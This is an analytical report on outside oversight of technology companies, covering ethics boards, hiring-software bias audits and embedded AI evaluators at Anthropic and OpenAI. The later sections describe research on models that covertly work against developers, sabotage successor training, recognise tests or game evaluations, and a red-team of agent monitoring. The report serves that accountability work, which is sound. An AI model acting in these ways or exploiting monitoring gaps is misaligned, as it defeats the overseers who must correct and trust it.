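Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The council discussed the plan with OpenAI in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, every member objected. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children would gain access to the erotic conversations. One member referred to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned OpenAI against creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite such concerns.

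Figures supported the worry about children. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's age check at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would have been around 12 million people.

OpenAI kept developing the feature for about two more months. In early March it postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products, and later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes this to concerns among employees and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits the advisers. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also mentions the unreliable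 age check and a wish to wait for long-term research. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the council contributed. Its objection probably wasn't decisive, because the company didn't stop in January. But the objection may have strengthened the case that employees and investors were making, especially once newspapers reported it. The public learned about the vote from the Wall Street Journal, so the council's influence may have depended on a leak.

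Here, as in the Axon vote, the company chose its own advisers, and they told it clearly not to do something it wanted to do. Critics of paid ethics advice expect advisers chosen this way to soften unwelcome findings, but these advisers didn't. They couldn't make the company listen, however. Their other jobs may have helped them stay independent. A professor who earns $15,000 a year from Axon can afford to lose it, unlike a consultant who lives on such contracts.

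### Advice that leaves no record

These cases are well known because they ended in conflict, which makes them a poor sample of outside ethics boards. When a company drops an idea after a phone call from an adviser, there is nothing to announce or investigate. The public knows about Axon's social media tool mainly because board members mentioned it when they left.

Public records can make ethics boards look either weaker or more independent than they usually are. Suppose one board gives 50 pieces of advice in a year, and the company quietly follows 45 and rejects five. Another board gives five, and its company rejects them all. If one rejection at each company reaches the press, the two boards look equally useless from outside. A third board might approve everything it sees and never appear in the press.

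Advice given inside a company is even harder to trace. Schuett and colleagues say an internal DeepMind committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but their source is DeepMind's own account. That account may well be accurate, but DeepMind probably wouldn't have published an article about a time when it ignored the committee.

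Each time a board gave advice, its secretary could record in a dated log what the company planned, what the board recommended and what the company did. The board could publish the log two years later, when most commercial secrets have lost their value. Readers could then see whether the company had changed its plans and whether the board had ever asked for anything difficult.

### Meta's Oversight Board

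Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board powers that the other boards lacked. Users and the company can ask the board to decide whether a post should stay up, and its rulings bind Meta. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

Meta funds the Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The trust finances a separate company that contracts with the members. The annual budget was $20 million when Schuett and colleagues described it, several hundred times what DeepMind Health gave its reviewers. The 22 members worked part-time for a reported six-figure salary. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta still appoints the trustees, so it keeps some influence, but it can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by cancelling the next payment.

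The Oversight Board's binding power covers decisions about individual posts, which rarely matter much to Meta's profits, whereas a ruling against a new product could cost the company a great deal. On broader policy, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. The Board tracks how many of them Meta carries out, which is more than most companies disclose. However, easy requests raise that count, and checking it often requires information from Meta.

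In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the Board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure. Although the Board had a trust and could issue binding rulings, it had no way to stop the company's most important policy change in years. But unlike Axon's board, it could carry on working after publicly criticizing the change.

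The Oversight Board now wants AI developers to accept outside oversight as well, and in October 2026 it addressed an open letter to them, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. The Board has an obvious interest in the subject, since it could offer itself as a model or even as the overseer. Schuett and colleagues see some advantages in one external board that works for several companies, because it would gain experience, spread its costs and depend less on any one client.

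### Choosing a design

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They don't recommend one design for every company. On several of these choices, existing boards differ in how much control the company keeps.

| Choice | More control for the company | Less control for the company |
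|---|---|---|
| First members | Directors appoint them (Axon) | A formation committee appoints them (Meta) |
| Later members | The company has the final say (DeepMind Health from 2018) | A committee of the board selects them (Meta) |
| Money | The company pays members directly (Axon) | A trust holds several years' funding (Meta) |
| Publication | No public reports (Axon's second council) | Members publish when they like (DeepMind Health in 2017) |
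| Legal force | Advice only (all except Meta) | Binding rulings on posts (Meta) |

Some of these options might have changed what happened. OpenAI's council learned about the erotic feature after the company had planned it, so its members needed earlier information more than a bigger budget. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency. A council with the right to call its own meetings could have discussed the feature in October, when Altman announced it, instead of three months later.

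For Axon, binding decisions would have mattered more. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting a company's directors override its ethics board if they reach the same majority. Axon's ethics board opposed the pilot by two to one, so at least two-thirds of the directors would have had to vote for it, and each would have been personally responsible for that vote. But the rule would also have had to cover public announcements, because Smith announced a use of the drones that nobody had asked the ethics board about.

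DeepMind Health's reviewers had good access and could publish, but nothing protected the panel from being shut down. A contract could have required whoever owned the business to keep the panel for five years, but an owner that broke it would usually have had to pay damages at worst. If the damages had been five years of the panel's budget, Google would have owed £250,000, which it could easily afford.

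A strong external board also has drawbacks. Its members take longer to learn how the company works, and the company can withhold information or bury it in long documents. Other teams may check a product less carefully if they expect the board to catch any problems. Schuett and colleagues also doubt that many companies will set up a board with real power, because such a board would reduce their own.

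They list several ways to put pressure on a company without legal power. Board members can publish their advice or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. Most of the reversals here fit this list fairly well. Google's employees ended its council, resignations preceded Axon's pause, and employees and investors helped stop OpenAI's erotic feature. Shareholders had less success at Axon, where a foundation proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones and management argued that the drones could save lives.

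This pressure depends on publicity, and on employees or investors who share the board's concern. Few of them may object if a product harms people they never meet, such as rejected job applicants. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is important but "law needs to be a backstop". A law could require companies to get a board's approval before launching certain products, as researchers in the United States must before starting most studies on people. It could instead require only an outside check with published results, as New York City did for hiring software.

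## What bias audits changed

Two makers of hiring software paid for outside reviews before New York City required bias audits of such software. Stanford University held back research grants until applicants had discussed the risks of their projects. In a third case, researchers tested face-analysis software without asking the companies that sold it. Comparing these reviews gives some idea of whether organizations respond to a contract, a legal duty, money or publicity. The evidence on cause and effect is weak because nobody assigned the types of review at random. Only the face-analysis researchers measured the same companies' products before and after their review.

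### Two audits under contract

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded interviews and simple games. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, reviewed one use of the software, a ready-made test for early-career applicants. The highest scorers went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

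ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) likens the audit to "an extended conversation". ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a HireVue client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the software might fail, then worked out remedies with HireVue. ORCAA didn't look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue told The Markup that it hadn't restricted ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use. O'Neil said she couldn't comment. If HireVue's account is right, the company didn't impose the narrow scope.

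ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that the use it had studied wasn't necessarily representative of HireVue's business, and that it had taken the company's word on whether the remedies were in place. HireVue quoted the favourable conclusion in its press release and called the test "a representative use case". People had to sign a legal agreement before they could read ORCAA's caveats.

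The policy researcher Alex Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied this, and the company pointed out that its press release had specified which test ORCAA examined. But anyone who read only the press release would have thought the result applied more widely than ORCAA thought it did.

ORCAA's report lists 20 remedies. HireVue had finished or begun six of them before the audit and completed four afterwards, while the other ten were in progress or planned. One of the four changed how HireVue handled the roughly 5% of videos that had gone to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically,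 which closed the gap. ORCAA doesn't report what scores the short answers received, so we can't tell whether the change helped these applicants.

HireVue's biggest change had little to do with the audit. When it published the results in January 2021, it also announced that it would stop judging applicants by their facial movements. It had begun to phase this out before ORCAA started work. The company's official reason, given by Zuloaga (2021) in *Industry leadership*, was that visual data added little to what the software could learn from applicants' words. Parker said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal finding that the benefit didn't justify the concern. A member of HireVue's advisory board had also resigned, and the privacy group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (EPIC, 2021).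 These critics probably influenced the decision more than the auditor HireVue paid.

The audit of Pymetrics, which assesses applicants through games, was more thorough. Engler compares the two in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. Researchers from Northeastern University examined Pymetrics' source code, data and documents, and tested seven models, some chosen at random from those of recent clients. They didn't tell the company in advance what they would do. Their funding came as a grant before they had any results, and they kept the right to publish.

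The researchers found that Pymetrics' process for building models met the legal standard for non-discrimination, but they didn't disclose bias figures for the finished models. *Who audits the auditors* notes that the researchers also never tested whether the games identify the best applicants. A tool that chose applicants at random could also pass a bias test. The resulting paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), had eight authors, four of whom worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Engler's account mentions no change to the software, perhaps because the researchers found little to fix.

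Engler thinks it matters that the academics had other income while ORCAA depended on clients. The Gujarat experiment supports the general point that financial dependence affects audits, but two audits aren't enough to show that it explains the difference between them, especially if ORCAA chose its own scope.

### New York's law

Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, took effect in July 2023. Employers that use these tools must have them independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit, and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it,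 although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, and employers decide whether their own tools qualify. The city's final rules limited the law to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides human decisions. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), several of one lawyer's clients put their audits aside after the rules changed a definition.

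In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the study based on this search, records only 18 confirmed audit reports and 13 confirmed notices to applicants. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an employer with no report may be breaking the law or may not use the kind of hiring tool it covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, the clearest change in the study. Nobody knows whether that made its hiring fairer, since the people who took over may be more biased than the software.

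Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said they had employer clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. They also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. The auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

Hiding a bad result can cost an employer less than posting it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that, hiding the report costs it about $27,000 on average. Posting the report could give people evidence to sue for discrimination, and they might win far more. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often decide against hiring her because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a fault they can't fix.

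*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest collection of these audits, 116 published by November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to find. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them, so some employers did publish unflattering results. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

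Many of the 116 audits were poor. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the auditor didn't know it for a large majority. Some auditors used invented test data, and one generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores will usually find no bias, because the scores have nothing to do with race or sex.

### How the city enforced it

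The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

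All 32 companies in the review had posted something, so it can't show how many others withheld a report. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

The city may now be getting stricter. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told clients that the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its early priorities. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, which suggests that some have never done so.

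### Grants held back at Stanford

In 2020 Stanford began requiring an ethics review for grants from one of its AI research programmes. Applicants describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. Professors from several disciplines respond and may ask for changes, and applicants receive the money only after the process is complete. David Magnus, who helped design the scheme, had earlier questioned whether portfolios could reveal the quality of hospital ethicists' work.

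*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it considered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to consult a wider range of people, possible misuse of the research, and who was missing from the data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

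So few people replied that the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The survey also relies on researchers' own accounts of a process run by colleagues at their university, and the people who ran that process wrote the evaluation. A stronger study would have compared the proposals before and after review, with a follow-up two years later on whether the researchers had kept their promises.

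### Face analysis tested without permission

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that the programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The paper named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji told The Markup that this was meant to start a public conversation.

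Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first study | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
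| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates much like those the named companies started with. One would expect this if naming the companies caused the improvement. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers would use. And because these companies had received the results privately before publication, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the embarrassment.

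These results are now out of date. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product, a ban it later extended indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that classified people by sex. Researchers had kept the subject in the news, but the protests probably had more influence on when IBM and Amazon acted.

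### What moved the organizations

Publicity has the best record in these cases. Parker gave bad press as a reason for dropping facial analysis, and the companies named in *Gender Shades* made large improvements within about a year and a half of the first test. This record somewhat overstates publicity's effect, though, because critical studies that companies ignore seldom become famous. Publicity also works better for some faults than for others. Raji, who called it "a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry," pointed out that people can see what software got wrong in a photograph, while bias in setting interest rates is harder to picture.

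Stanford withheld grant money until researchers went through the review, so everyone who wanted a grant took part. New York's law didn't get every employer to take part, because employers could privately decide that it didn't apply to them, and for two years they had little reason to fear a check. New York's experience is therefore poor evidence of what a well-enforced legal duty would do. A city could adopt Stanford's approach by refusing contracts to any company that hadn't filed its audit.

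The two contracted audits, of HireVue and Pymetrics, seem to have led to the least change, although a company may quietly fix a fault before an auditor arrives. Both companies also volunteered to be audited, and companies that expect a bad result have good reason not to.

### What a certified auditor would have added

Certifying auditors would have helped most in New York. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law largely lets auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The arithmetic is simple enough that the audit firm Eticas has automated it, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. A competent auditor is more useful for refusing to test a tool on random numbers, or for saying that too much data is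 missing to draw a conclusion. Some of the Comptroller's 17 possible problems concerned the quality of the audit or the auditor's independence, but even an excellent auditor couldn't have made an employer post the report.

Nobody seriously questioned O'Neil's ability in HireVue's case. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI auditor certification group ForHumanity, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that reports like those on HireVue and Pymetrics were really "a consulting gig". A professional rule might have stopped HireVue from calling the review an audit, or made it print ORCAA's caveats beside the favourable quotation. Without such a rule, a certificate just gives the client something else to advertise. HireVue commissioned another audit from a specialist in workplace psychology, and the summary it published (HireVue, 2021) opens with a section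 on the auditor's identity and credentials.

Stanford's panel needed people from different disciplines more than a shared qualification. It also had the power to delay a grant, which an exam could not have given it.

Certification could even have hindered *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini was a student, and Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the companies they tested, so a strict independence rule would have barred her from auditing it. Their results were persuasive because anyone with the photographs and access to the software could repeat the test. A certificate might have made the work harder for Amazon to dismiss when it disputed the follow-up study. But if the law had allowed only licensed auditors to test these products, the study with the best evidence of change might never have happened.

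## Outside assessors at the leading AI companies

Outsiders could test the face-analysis software that Buolamwini and Gebru studied, but they can't examine a model that is still in training or the safeguards its developer uses internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting outside assessors to work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. These assessors see far more than most ethics boards did, but the companies choose them and can remove some of what they write.

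### Why assessors want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late. Some of the worst failures could happen while only the developer's staff are using a model, for example if it interferes with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal that. Models can also sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

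Apollo provides embedded evaluations, so it gains if people accept this argument. But assessors made similar complaints years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a report on early tests that ARC, the organization METR grew out of, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC wrote that it couldn't reliably judge the risks without testing the final version and doing some extra training itself.

### METR at Anthropic

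In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The following month, six METR staff began working inside the company, where they have company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

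An early test of these rights came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

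Anthropic's reason for removing evidence is plausible, because the best evidence of faster research is probably a description of how the company achieved it. But the same reason will apply to almost any report on this subject, so the public will usually have to rely on METR's judgment. This is a bigger problem because METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor with the same access could form a separate view before reading METR's. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion, and Anthropic would not have to publish its secrets.

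### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each group's job.

- Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's visible reasoning would give it away.
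- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

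Goodfire's work is closer to advice than to assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. The other three mainly aim to inform the public.

The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
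|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR relies on donations | OpenAI offers its assessors money or free use of its models, and some decline | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
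| Redaction or delay | Anthropic can remove some non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions |
| How it ends | No fixed end, and no law stops Anthropic from ending it | After four months | After six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |

Transluce confirms that its access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed list. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

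The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing any results about an unreleased model, even if it finds that the model deceives its users. Transluce will examine at least one such model, which only OpenAI's staff can use. It will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take complaints about access or redactions to the same committee. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay releases, which means the committee could act on the unpublished findings.

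Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder for employees to warn the public through an assessor.

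These terms are still much better than those OpenAI published a year earlier. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. Anthropic's pledge probably helped, since Altman's came in response to it. If so, competition between the two companies helped assessors without any professional body bargaining for them.

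METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) later described wider monitoring. This doesn't prove that the review caused the change, because OpenAI may already have been planning it.

### Where the assessors' money comes from

Transluce has a written independence policy, and neither the organization nor its staff will take payment for the OpenAI pilot. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that companies gave it computing credits and access that the public didn't have. An evaluator that can't afford to buy its own computing has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it, even though the credits aren't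 income.

Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Goodfire offers a platform for analysing the inside of a model. AI developers are obvious customers for both. An assessor could be gentler with a developer to please a possible buyer, or harsher because a developer with gaps in its monitoring needs a better tool. Goodfire has shown some willingness to turn money down. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

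Accenture's arrangement is the closest to ordinary client-pays auditing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, well above the rate at which METR has been raising money. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government money would be better.

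Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which gives it some independence. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a report that a leading model was unsafe could discourage those businesses. Pooled funding would remove Anthropic's control over the fee, but it wouldn't remove this conflict of interest. Anthropic could also still choose the evaluator, unless whoever ran the pool assigned the work, as in Gujarat.

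Nonprofit assessors have critics too. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organizations, published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the members belong to one network. They share board members and advisers, and they grew with donations from effective altruism, a movement whose donors include many people worried about AI catastrophes. Some of their leaders come from the industry, such as the chief executive of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

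These ties matter, but the donors and the AI companies want different things. A donor who fears a catastrophe has little reason to pay for false reassurance. Donors are more likely to influence what the evaluators study. A team funded to study loss of control over AI probably won't spend its time at OpenAI looking for discrimination against job applicants, even if such discrimination harms more people this year.

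Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises the disclosure but argues that rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. A code of conduct could address some of these conflicts by barring staff from assessing companies where they have close ties. But the field is small, so a strict rule might exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

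Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. More money could fix the staffing, but the lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here because bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't dismiss them if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, though it would get bad publicity.

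### An outside opinion on model welfare

Most embedded assessors check how a model behaves. Anthropic has also asked outsiders for help with the moral question of whether its treatment of a model could wrong that model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave early access to Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Eleos interviewed the model at length about its experiences and preferences, and Anthropic published a summary with the release. The model's claims about its consciousness changed depending on how Eleos approached the subject. Eleos warned that such answers aren't enough to show whether a model has experiences.

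The interviews are closer to ethics advice than a test for deception is. Another laboratory could repeat them, but that wouldn't settle what the answers mean or what Anthropic owes the model if there is a small chance it can suffer.

It is also unclear which answer would suit the client. If Eleos had concluded that Claude probably has interests, Anthropic might have felt obliged to limit profitable uses of it, but simply commissioning the review made the company look conscientious. In August 2025 Anthropic let the model end some abusive conversations. It cited its own welfare testing, which had found that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks, so we can infer little about Eleos's influence from the decision.

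### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor the risks of its models, set up controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check those controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

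The accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for the board committee to meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

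Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, and it will write those standards itself. People who trust auditors usually have in mind a test that the company didn't write and can fail. Under the accord, a company with modest standards could pass easily, while one with stricter standards might fail.

The accord also has no penalties. Missing the December deadline would embarrass a company and annoy the White House, which may be enough to make all six hire an assessor but is less likely to make them hire a demanding one. A contract signed on 31 December for a two-week review of one minor safeguard would arguably keep the promise. The government may go further, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

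OpenAI has already presented its four pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from earlier in September. The accord's loose wording may have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman had promised.

### The auditors' complaint

Audit firms soon complained that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai adds that it has no rules on conflicts of interest, so a firm might help design a developer's safeguards and then assess them. The firm might also agree to such a narrow scope that customers mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants reports to describe what the assessor did and didn't examine. That information would have helped readers of HireVue's press release.

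The people making this complaint, including Desai and the auditor who wrote in Federal News Network, sell audits. Rules on qualifications would probably favour firms like theirs, which already have accreditation and staff who know how to satisfy an accreditor, over a nonprofit such as METR. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The complaint is still correct, because nothing in the accord would stop a company from hiring a firm that had never tested an AI model.

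Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these risks. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that could be proven false. Nobody has a settled method for assessing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on existing tests because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements based on evidence that outsiders can't see.

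Cotra's argument counts against both certifying auditors too early and redacting reports heavily. When Anthropic removes most of the informative evidence from a METR report, other researchers can't learn from METR's methods or point out its mistakes. Some safeguards are easier to audit than a model's intentions. For example, a competent outsider can check whether a company's monitoring covers every training run without any theory of those intentions. The accord could usefully start with checks like this.

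### Rival American proposals

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and the industry. It warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law requiring assessment might not solve either problem.

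Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating the most capable models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they would require.

| Proposal | Main features |
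|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some harms to third parties |

The MONITOR Act resembles the approval rule for research on people, except that the government would give the approval, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient reviewer. But if the regulator looked only at finished models, it would miss the earlier problems that led Apollo to ask for access during training.

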